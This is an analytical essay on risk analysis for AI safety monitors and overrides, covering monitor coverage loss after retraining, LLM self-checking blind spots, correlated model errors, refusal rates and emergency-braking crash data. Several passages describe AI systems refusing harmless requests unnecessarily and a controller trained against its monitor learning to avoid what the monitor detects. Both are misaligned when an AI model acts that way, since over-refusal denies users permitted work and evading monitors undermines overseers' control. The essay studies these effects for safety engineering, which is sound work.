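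A branch probability measured with one version of a learned component doesn't hold for the next. The analyst should record which versions of the controller and monitor were tested, and remove the probability from the tree when either changes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned component, which is much more work than testing them separately.

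Until those tests are complete, the previous version's accident rate isn't a safe upper limit, since the car's rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 with the new controller. A safe limit for this car is the new controller's crash rate with no credit for the monitor, 0.418 per km. If the vessel's monitor is separate from the controller, it loses credit only on the branch for hazards the controller causes, because retraining doesn't change how pumps and valves fail.

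### How far the result extends

Terrosi and colleagues offer their figures as proof that the effect can occur, and say the experiment doesn't show how common it is. The car was still very unsafe when training stopped. Without the monitor, even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 km at the easiest level. They also followed only one controller through training, and another training run might have produced a different pattern. A mature controller has fewer easy errors left to remove, so the monitor's coverage might change less between versions, or might already be low.

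They ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alerts would worsen the loss of coverage. It plausibly would, because the controller would learn to avoid the situations the monitor can detect. The controller may become safer, but the monitor's past success would then give little indication of how it will handle the remaining errors.

There seems to be no direct replication. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies a related problem in monitors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. An update can change what those numbers mean, so the monitor's signal may degrade. In the car, the lidar signal still meant the same thing, and only the mix of emergencies had changed.

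The paper tests a method for predicting which monitors an update will damage. On kinds of update the predictor had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with actual damage, compared with 0.58 for the best simple baseline. A correlation this strong can help engineers decide which monitors to retest first, but they can't derive a new branch probability from it. The study covered only two models, and on a model the predictor had not seen, its advantage was too small to meet the paper's own threshold.

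### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Most research on monitors for learned components concentrates on detecting wrong predictions, according to a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. Detection alone doesn't show what happens to the vehicle afterwards. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can include the consequences. They give each outcome a safety score and a mission score, then average over the situations tested:

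- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score that a perfect model would achieve minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

If the safety score simply counts accidents, the first two measures relate directly to the terms used for aircraft collision avoidance:

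safety gain = resolved − induced

residual hazard = unresolved + induced

Over a century, the vessel's override has a safety gain of 10 − 1 = 9 and a residual hazard of 5 + 1 = 6. The risk ratio is the residual hazard divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard. These definitions therefore include the harm a monitor does, but an analyst can't recover the number of induced accidents from the two totals.

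Researchers often use a simpler version, in which the model gets each image right or wrong and the monitor accepts or rejects it. Safety gain is the share of all images that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected, residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor accepted, and availability cost is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected. Under this version, a rejection can never reduce safety, so the calculation omits induced accidents.

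Guerin and colleagues show how much the choice matters by scoring the same monitors in two ways:

| Test | What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car and pedestrian | Accidents and time in motion | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing | Errors about possible landing areas | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not used |
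| Drone landing | Safety of the area finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not used |

In the car test, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars while faults such as smoke or sun glare affect the camera images. On single images, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors and raised few false alarms. In the simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut the time the car spent moving by 80%. One false alarm was enough to stop the car for the rest of the run, so even a low rate of false alarms per image greatly reduced driving time. The accident figures come from only 53 runs, about 8 of which would have ended in an accident without the monitor.

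In an emergency, the drone has to find somewhere to land. Its monitor checks each candidate area and rejects those that seem to contain a road or a building. If no area is left, the drone opens a parachute where it is. Rejecting a good area can therefore make the landing more dangerous, and in some cases the safety gain was negative. This did not show up when only errors in judging candidate areas were scored.

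### Three monitors for a runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the simpler version to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. By a strict standard for locating the runway, the network made an error on about a fifth of them.

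The experiments compared three monitors. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude fall within the approach the designers specified. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges is unusual compared with the training images. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks whether the network's internal features differ from those behind its correct detections.

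The last column below is an added comparison. It gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
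| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Combining the ODD and OOD monitors lowers the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability cost of 0.275. But the pair rejects 35% of images, and rejecting images at random at that rate would lower the hazard almost as much. Replacing the OOD monitor with the OMS monitor gives the same residual hazard and a lower availability cost. The OMS monitor is the only one of the three that clearly beats random rejection on its own, probably because it examines what the network did with the image rather than whether the image looks unusual.

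Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors complement each other, since their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. They also consider the remaining availability too low for a safety-critical system. With all three monitors in use, the system discards 39% of the images that the network interpreted correctly.

A low residual hazard can also be misleading by itself. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise to the images, the OOD monitor lowered the residual hazard from 0.816 to zero, with an availability cost of 0.184. The safety gain of 0.816 and the availability cost add up to 1, so the monitor had rejected every image. Rejecting every image is a reasonable response to a failed camera, provided something else can guide the aircraft.

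Availability cost doesn't account for what happens when the monitor rejects a runway position and no other source can supply one. One missing position hardly matters when the next image arrives moments later, but a long run of rejections just before touchdown could force the crew to abandon the landing, which carries its own risk. The measures treat each image separately, so they don't distinguish a run of rejections from the same number scattered over many landings.

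### A fault tree for emergency braking

A fault tree can keep unneeded interventions among the hazards. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, build one for a car in which a learned object detector looks for obstacles and an OOD detector looks for unfamiliar images. The car brakes if either one raises an alarm. Their analysis has two top events:

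missed stop = (obstacle present) · (object detector misses it or runs out of time) · (OOD detector raises no alarm)

unneeded stop = (no obstacle) · [(object detector reports one) + (OOD detector raises an alarm)]

The second detector adds an input to an AND gate in the first formula and to an OR gate in the second. It can therefore only reduce missed stops and only increase unneeded ones, unless it also changes how the object detector works. The same separation of failures to act from unneeded actions removed the negations from the two-role formula for harm.

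The tree also shows that the OOD detector can correctly flag an unfamiliar image and still make the car brake unnecessarily, for example when heavy rain makes the image unfamiliar but the road is clear. A test that scored the detector only on recognising unfamiliar images would count this alarm as a success.

Yuhas and Easwaran give a missed stop a severity of 3, because it can lead to a head-on collision, and an unneeded stop a severity of 1, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind:

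risk = 3 × P(missed stop) + 1 × P(unneeded stop).

The researchers trained the object detector and the OOD detector on simulated images with little or no rain, then tested the system with rain of up to 90% intensity. Both detectors had to run on the same small processor, and the car ignored any result that took longer than 250 milliseconds. A slow OOD detector could therefore cause the object detector to miss an obstacle, even though the two networks were separate. By adjusting both networks together, the researchers reduced the risk from 0.634 to 0.210 without using more of the processor. They report a 42.3% reduction, which appears to be the difference between the two scores, while the relative reduction is 67%.

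Most of the remaining risk comes from unneeded stops. Because these have a severity of 1, the risk score implies that the system wrongly commanded braking on 11% to 21% of the images. At four images a second, a car in these mostly rainy conditions would receive an unneeded command at least once every two and a half seconds on average. The car would be unusable, even though its risk score is a third of the original.

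The result also depends on the severities. If an unneeded stop were as severe as a missed one, the score with the OOD detector would be between 0.42 and 0.63, compared with at least 0.63 without it. At the upper end of that range, the detector would bring almost no benefit.

Yuhas and Easwaran assume that the two detectors' results are independent when both finish in time. Their justification is that the two networks were trained separately, but both were trained on the same clips and receive images from the same camera. Heavy rain might make the object detector less accurate and the OOD detector more likely to raise an alarm, which would make the system safer than the independence assumption implies. An oddly shaped obstacle in clear weather might cause both to fail. An analyst could use measured joint probabilities instead, as Tolo and Andrews propose.

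They also treat successive images as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Rain lasts much longer than a quarter of a second, so missed stops and unneeded stops tend to come in runs. Converting the probabilities per image into accidents per hour requires knowing how long those runs last.

### When an unneeded stop can cause a crash

Terrosi and colleagues leave accidents caused by the monitor to future research, although they note that other vehicles often rear-ended some autonomous cars during road tests. They also suggest that a controller might learn bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that would make the monitor brake. Training would then cause more unneeded stops as well as lowering coverage.

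At stage 5 and the easiest level, the monitor raised a false alarm on 0.6% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second and the car's top speed of 50 km/h, that is about 4.3 false alarms per km. The brake prevented 0.165 crashes per km, so if each false alarm caused a separate stop, the brake would cause more crashes than it prevented once more than about 4% of those stops led to a crash. At stage 2, the corresponding limit was about 7.5%. Several consecutive false alarms may belong to one stop, which would raise these limits. Slower driving would produce more false alarms per km and lower them.

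Later studies cover parts of this question. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a learned monitor that watched a learned driving system and could trigger braking in simulation. The collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, a risk ratio of 0.37. The 23.7% includes any collisions that the braking caused, but doesn't separate them from those it failed to prevent. Because the collision rate without the monitor was so high, the test is also weak evidence about ordinary driving, where nearly every alarm would be false.

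*Dual Stress* (2026) tested a monitor for a conventional controller. The researchers replayed 85 scenarios in which the monitor had raised an alarm, applied full braking from the moment of the alarm, and avoided 82 collisions. They had not yet replayed the scenarios with braking at times when there was no alarm, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on the monitor's timing. In *RESCUE*, random alarms often did as well as the robot monitors.

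*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) directly checks whether emergency braking causes collisions. In simulated crossings, the emergency brake acted in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions and in 799 of 71,497 trials that needed no braking. None of its interventions caused a collision.

This is good evidence, but 799 harmless stops show with 95% confidence only that the chance of harm per unneeded stop is below about 0.4%. Whether that is low enough depends on how rare real emergencies are. If 1 crossing in 10,000 would otherwise end in an avoidable collision, the brake makes about 147 unneeded stops for each emergency in which it acts. Assuming it prevents the collision each time, it does more good than harm if the chance of harm per unneeded stop is below 0.7%, so the test is sufficient. If the figure is 1 in 100,000, the limit falls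 to 0.07%, and the researchers would need about 4,400 harmless stops in a row to show that the brake meets it. The simulated traffic also has to include vehicles following closely behind, since they are the main reason a sudden stop is dangerous.

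## Experiments in which one model makes and catches the errors

The brake in the car experiments was separate software with its own sensor, whereas one model both runs the vessel and decides when to intervene. An event tree therefore needs the probability that the model misses an error, given that the model made it. The vessel's event tree uses an invented value of 0.8 for this branch. The closest measurements come from large language models, programs trained to continue text, which developers often ask to check their own work.

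### The same error as the model's own and as the user's

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears to be their own. The test places the same mistake, word for word, either in the user's message or in the model's half-finished reply, which the model then continues. If a model corrects the mistake only in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain its failure to correct it in its own reply.

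Fourteen open models took the test. None was a reasoning model, the type that developers train to write out long working before answering. The test sets were 286 trivial questions (such as 1 + 1), 1,313 school maths problems with an inserted error, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had really made. The averages were:

| Test set | Missed as the model's own | Missed as the user's | Degree of dependence |
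|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 0.501 | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| School maths | 0.817 | 0.119 | 0.79 |
| Harder maths | 0.800 | 0.380 | 0.68 |

A miss means the model did not reach the right final answer, so the figures include errors it detected but failed to correct.

Tsui summarises the gap as a "blind spot", which is 1 minus the share corrected as the model's own divided by the share corrected as the user's. It averages 64.5%. If m is the miss rate on the model's own errors and p the rate on the user's, then

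1 − (1 − m) / (1 − p) = (m − p) / (1 − p),

which is the degree of dependence in THERP, the human reliability method. The last column of the table can therefore go straight into the THERP formula. Both sets of maths problems fall between high and complete dependence.

### A worked conversion

A model that made 1,000 errors like those in the school maths set would miss 817 of them at the measured rate. That is nearly seven times the 119 it would miss if making an error had no effect on the chance of catching it.

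The next table shows the vessel calculation with both rates. The override misses 0.119 of the sequences that start from causes other than the controller, and the columns differ only in the controller's own errors.

| | Assuming independence | With the measured dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes | 0.10 × 0.119 = 0.0119 | 0.10 × 0.119 = 0.0119 |
| Controller's own errors | 0.05 × 0.119 = 0.0060 | 0.05 × 0.817 = 0.0409 |
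| Unneeded overrides | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Overpressures a year at the relief valve | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| Accidents a year | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

An analysis that assumed independence would miss more than half of the accidents. The match between 0.817 and the vessel's invented 0.8 is a coincidence, because results on school maths are not evidence about pressure vessels.

A smaller degree of dependence can produce a larger error in the estimated miss rate. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 2.6% of the user's errors and 34.5% of its own. Its degree of dependence is only 0.33, but an analyst who assumed independence would underestimate how often it misses its own errors by a factor of 13. The better a model is at catching other people's errors, the larger the dependence term's share of the rate at which it misses its own.

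The gap seems to come largely from training. In several common training sets for chat models, the typical example contains no word that signals a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the miss rate on school maths fell from 0.817 to 0.204. Further training on 5,306 examples that included self-correction reduced one model's blind spot by 76%, and reasoning models showed little or no gap.

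Every item in these test sets contains an error, so the results don't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a correct answer. An analyst would need the rate of this failure of commission before crediting the remedy.

### Errors that models make unprompted

Inserted errors may appear in answers to questions that a model finds easy. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made themselves, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. One of the three, Qwen2.5-7B, had corrected 89.5% of the inserted school maths errors when they appeared in the user's message, but it corrected only 6.4% of its own maths errors, or 12.5% when the hardest problems were excluded.

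This is probably because problems that are hard for a model to solve are also hard for it to check. Tests with inserted errors mostly leave this out and measure the effect of where the error appears in the conversation. An analyst who wants a rate for a model's genuine errors would have to start from about 0.9, not 0.119, even if the check ran in a new conversation. However, these samples are small and contain only errors the model had already left uncorrected, which are probably harder than average.

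In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used genuine errors on a larger scale. They had 37 open models solve problems from nine test sets, then had models check their own answers and those of related and unrelated models. Strong solvers were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they or a related model had produced it. Results improved most when an unrelated model did the checking and least when a model checked its own answers.

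The improvement from checking can be measured as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. A checker that accepts every answer is right 80% of the time but produces no improvement. If a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If it accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. The share of wrong answers accepted is the branch probability for omission, and the share of correct answers rejected is the rate of unneeded overrides.

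Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, which seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that they have little or no blind spot. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from one family of reasoning models and 73% from another, compared with 1–2% for two older families. The errors that remain have survived one check by the same model. Similarly, the car's training removed mainly the crashes that the brake would have prevented.

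This creates another chance to count saves twice, because an error rate measured on finished answers already excludes whatever the model corrected while reasoning.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people marked each step of proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and a range of models then tried to find the errors. The benchmark reports the ordinary and harmonic means of two shares, correct steps accepted and wrong steps caught. Solving for the two shares gives an omission rate and a commission rate for each checker:

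| Checker | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

GPT-4.1 rarely raises a false alarm because it rarely objects to anything. Someone who tested it only on correct proofs would think it excellent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each caught the smallest share of errors when checking Gemini's proofs. Gemini's errors were therefore hard for both models to find, so authorship alone doesn't explain its poor result on its own work. *Hard2Verify* also found that taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by one model brought no meaningful improvement, whereas letting the model reason for longer did. Multiplying the miss probabilities of 16 checks would have predicted a nearly perfect result.

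### Fresh contexts and outside feedback

A developer can have a model check its work in a new conversation, without the history that led to the error. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tended to rate their own code and actions as safer or more correct in the original conversation than in a new one. One model's score for separating good code from bad, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to about 0.9 in the original. Simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference.

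The drop largely disappeared when the model rated code from another source in the same format. A developer who tests a checker on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will check its own work. Similarly, an engineer who starts tests with a failed pump would overestimate how well the vessel's override works.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found less benefit from a new context. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts containing 150 errors that Song had inserted. It found 27.1% of them in a fresh session and 28.3% in a single review in the original session. It did worse, at 22.7%, when it repeated the review in the original session. The miss probability was therefore above 0.7 in all three cases. The first version of the paper claimed that the fresh session outperformed a single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding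 a run whose records could not be verified. This is a small study by one author, but it is a reason not to assume that a new context restores independence.

Information from outside the model may help more. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024, as Song notes, that language models could not correct their own reasoning without it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested AI agents that look up answers with a search tool. When the material searched did not contain the answer to a question, an ordinary tool still returned irrelevant passages, and the agents often copied an answer from them. The experiment then let the tool refuse to return a result.

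The tool's refusal cut the average share of wrong answers on these questions from 64.5% to 10.5% for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Telling the agents in advance to abstain when unsure had much less effect. But the refusal hardly changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which abstained on 3.2% of the questions, up from 1.4%. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded it for answering "unknown", still gave wrong answers 94% of the time.

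An independent signal therefore earns credit only for a model that has been seen to act on it.

### When two models are wrong together

Using a different model as the checker should reduce dependence, but different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

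| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HELM, 71 models | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Hugging Face, 349 models | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture, and between more accurate models even after allowing for those similarities. An upgrade could therefore make errors rarer but the remaining ones harder for another model to catch. An engineer could not predict every overlap from the makers' names. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

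These figures are not yet branch probabilities, because they apply only after both models have failed. If a checker objects whenever its own answer differs, it misses an error with probability

P(checker wrong, given that the first model is wrong) × P(same answer, given that both are wrong).

Suppose, using invented figures, that each model is wrong on 20% of questions and the checker is wrong on 60% of those that the first model gets wrong. With the HELM figure of 0.6 for agreement, the checker misses 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the first model's errors. If failures were independent and wrong answers were random, it would miss 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.07. The checker also objects to a tenth of the correct answers, because the first model is right on 80% of questions and only the checker is wrong on 8%.

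*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to the branch probability required in a tree. It divides the share of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the share in which at least one is wrong, which in the example gives 0.072 / 0.28 = 0.26. The analyst still can't enter 0.26 in the tree, because the denominator includes questions that only the checker got wrong.

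Adding more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and failed independently, their majority would be right on about 98%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an automatic vote cannot identify which one.

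### Needed and unneeded refusals

A language model that refuses an instruction overrides the user, which is a success if the instruction is harmful and a failure of commission if it is harmless. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports how often agents that use software tools refuse harmful and harmless versions of its test tasks. It also scores the harm done when the agent doesn't refuse. The harm score matters in an event tree because an agent that accepts a harmful task may still fail to complete it, so a failure to refuse (an omission) doesn't always lead to an accident.

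A single refusal rate can hide the difference between the two kinds of refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models 36 prompts about biological research, five times each. Twelve of the prompts were benign.

| Model | All 180 runs refused | 60 benign runs refused | Other 120 runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 41.7% | 100% |

The last column follows from the other two. Opus 4.7 has the higher overall rate only because it refused more of the benign prompts. If all the other prompts called for refusal, both models had an observed omission rate of zero, with commission rates of 0.92 and 0.42. The observed omission rate is weak evidence because the 120 runs repeat only 24 prompts. Even if those prompts were a random sample of real demands, the true omission rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence.

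The commission rate also depends on wording. With one alternative framing of the same prompts, Amazon Nova Pro's overall refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%.

The number of unneeded refusals also depends on how many harmless requests look unsafe. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences under which models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding tasks. On harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the defences raised the refusal rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. Suppose a defence causes unneeded refusals on 0.5% of ordinary tasks and 16% of harmless tasks that look unsafe. An agent that handles 10,000 harmless tasks a year would make about 66 unneeded refusals if 100 of those tasks look unsafe, and 360 if 2,000 do.

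Omission rates vary just as much. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. At the first step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of tasks involving harassment and abuse but only 5.9% of those involving false information, so its omission rates were 0.68 and 0.94. Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2% of all the misuse tasks at the same step. Agents refused markedly more often over a complete run, where they could also stop partway through.

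An analyst should use the rate for the complete run as one branch, since the same model produces the first-step refusal and any later one. A late refusal may need its own branch, because an agent that stops halfway might leave a valve open or a payment half made, whereas one that declines to start a task leaves everything as it was.

Refusal rates from ordinary chat don't carry over to agents either. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models refused the same harmful requests less often when they had tools available, and even less often when told to use them.

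In all these refusal tests, the harmful instruction comes from a user, so the results apply to sequences that start outside the AI component. They don't measure how often a model would stop a harmful plan of its own, which corresponds to the vessel's self-caused sequences.

### From test items to accident sequences

Most wrong answers on a benchmark would never start an accident, and the few that could may be easier or harder to catch than the rest. In Song's study, the review in a fresh session found 40% of critical errors but only 18% of minor ones. The miss probability was 0.60 for critical errors and 0.73 overall. Song did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. In a plant, critical errors could easily be harder to catch than minor ones, since the most dangerous misreading may be the one that makes everything look normal.

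The choice of test items also affects the average miss rate. If an override misses 5% of common, obvious demands and 80% of rare, confusing ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 42.5%. If confusing demands make up 2% of those in service, the miss rate in service is 6.5%. But if the controller's own errors produce mainly confusing demands, the miss rate on the branch where the controller has erred will be close to 80%. Researchers who build difficult benchmarks have no reason to match either mix.

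The designs of these experiments apply to a plant better than their numerical results do. Engineers could run the vessel's controller in simulation until it makes genuine errors, then present each resulting plant state to the override twice, once with the controller keeping its memory of the decisions that led there and once with a fresh copy starting from the current readings. If the fresh copy caught many more of the errors, analysts could give some credit for clearing the memory before each check. If both copies missed the same errors, the dependence would lie in the model or its readings, and the plant would need a different source of information.

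## Records of deployed systems and accidents

Operating records cover the demands that really occur, in their actual proportions, which no set of test items can guarantee. Their weakness is that people usually record an event only when something goes wrong.

Automatic emergency braking is among the best documented barriers that can also cause accidents. It brakes a car when a collision seems imminent, but it can also brake when nothing is ahead, and the car may then be hit from behind. Some versions use learned perception, but crash records don't show which ones.

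### Crashes that emergency braking prevents

The largest study of the benefit is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share data with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). PARTS linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states and estimated that emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%).

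The analysts compared cars using a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much a group of similar cars was on the road from the number of times those cars were struck from behind, rather than from the distance they had driven. The method assumes that a system watching the road ahead doesn't affect how often someone else hits the car from behind.

| | Struck the car ahead | Struck from behind | Ratio |
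|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without emergency braking | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing 0.316 by 0.756 gives 0.42, a reduction of 58%. Adjusting for differences such as driver age, weather and model year lowers the reduction to 49%.

This comparison group is a poor choice for detecting harm. If emergency braking makes other cars hit the equipped car from behind more often, the number in the middle column rises, the ratio falls, and the system looks more effective. If the system raised the rate of being struck by 20%, the true reduction in striking crashes would be 39%, because 0.51 × 1.2 = 0.61. PARTS lists possible flaws in the control crashes among the study's limitations. Its later *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) defends the use of these control crashes by citing comparisons that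 used miles driven.

The 20% comes from an older study with a different design. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared crashes per insured vehicle year, so she could measure separately how often cars struck others and how often they were struck. Cars with a collision warning and emergency braking struck other cars 50% less often, but other cars struck them 20% more often. Cars with low-speed emergency braking but no warning were struck 12% less often, and cars with only a warning were struck 13% less often.

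Later research could settle this by using both designs on the same vehicles. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023) did so for crashes in which a pickup truck struck another vehicle. It compared them with crashes in which the truck was struck, and also calculated their rate per registered vehicle year.

#### Turning the benefit into credit

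An analyst can't credit the full 49% to the brake in an event tree. Every car in the PARTS studies with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so in some of the prevented crashes the driver heard the warning and braked. Cicchino found that a warning alone reduced striking crashes by 27%. If the warning leaves 73 of every 100 crashes and the full system leaves 50, the brake prevents 23 of the 73, or 32%. This split is rough because the two figures come from different groups of cars, but it shows how much of the credit may belong under a separate heading for the driver.

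The PARTS analysts also knew only what equipment each car had when it left the factory. They could not tell whether the driver had switched the system off or the system had braked before the crash. An equipped car could therefore have crashed because the system failed to detect the obstacle, responded late or was not on. An engineer who wants to reduce omissions would need to know which of these causes applied.

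Coverage also varies with the demand. PARTS found that emergency braking was less effective in the dark, on wet roads, on bends and in heavier vehicles, and that it reduced crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by only 9%. For crashes between vehicles, the PARTS injury study estimated a reduction of 55.3% in those with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% in those with serious or fatal ones. Using the overall 49% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries would somewhat overstate the system's effectiveness.

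### Braking with nothing ahead

Evidence of unneeded braking comes mainly from complaints. NHTSA has investigated several Honda models after drivers reported sudden braking with no obstacle in their path.

| Models | Date | Vehicles | Reports | Crashes | Crashes per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and CR-V | February 2022 | 1,732,000 | 278 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Accord and CR-V, more model years | April 2024 | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | 1.6 |
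| Insight and Passport | January 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 1.0 |

The figures in the top row come from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022), which opened the investigation. The crash count for 2024 comes from NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), which upgraded the investigation and also listed 93 injury incidents. According to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (2024), that upgrade is the last step before the agency can seek a recall. The crashes are only possibly related to the suspected defect.

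Between 2022 and 2024, the number of vehicles under investigation rose by about 70%, but the number of reports rose almost fivefold. The cars had covered more miles by then, and publicity about the investigation may have encouraged other owners to report. Reports could have risen for these reasons even if the brakes had not become less reliable, so reports per vehicle are a poor measure of how often unneeded braking happens.

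Comparing two lists shows roughly how many incidents are missing. For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA had 106 reports and Honda had 412. Removing duplicates left 475, so 43 incidents appeared on both lists. If the lists were independent, Honda's would contain the same share of all incidents as of NHTSA's 106, which is 43/106, or 41%. The total would then be 412 / 0.41, or about 1,000, so more than half the incidents would be on neither list.

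Even 1,000 is probably too low, because an owner who complains to one body is more likely to complain to the other, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Owners who never complain hardly enter the calculation. Some may have had reason not to persist. Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* reports complaints that dealership staff dismissed the braking as "normal AEB [automatic emergency braking] operation".

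A legal outcome does not show how often a system brakes unnecessarily. Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda* reports that Honda acknowledged its system had flaws but argued that imperfection alone did not make it legally defective. A court can accept that argument without deciding whether the system prevents more crashes than it causes.

A software update can quickly change how often a safety system creates hazards. In November 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars in the US because an update could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. An estimate of that rate based on the previous month's operation would have been out of date as soon as the cars received the update.

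### Benefit and harm on one scale

Cicchino estimated that emergency braking with a warning could have prevented almost a million police-reported rear-end crashes in the US in 2014 if every vehicle had it. With roughly 250 million registered vehicles, that is about 400 prevented crashes a year per 100,000 vehicles. Since the system halves crashes in which the equipped vehicle rear-ends another, the rate without it would be about 800.

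There are two ways to put the harm on the same scale. Each ordinary rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so a typical vehicle should be about as likely to be struck as to strike another. A 20% increase in being struck would then add about 160 crashes a year per 100,000 vehicles. The Honda investigation gives a far smaller figure of 1.6 per 100,000 vehicles, even if all 47 crashes had happened in a single year.

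| Crashes a year per 100,000 vehicles | Harm from Cicchino's increase | Harm from the Honda reports |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 800 | 800 |
| Resolved | 400 | 400 |
| Unresolved | 400 | 400 |
| Induced | 160 | 1.6 |
| Risk ratio | 0.70 | 0.50 |

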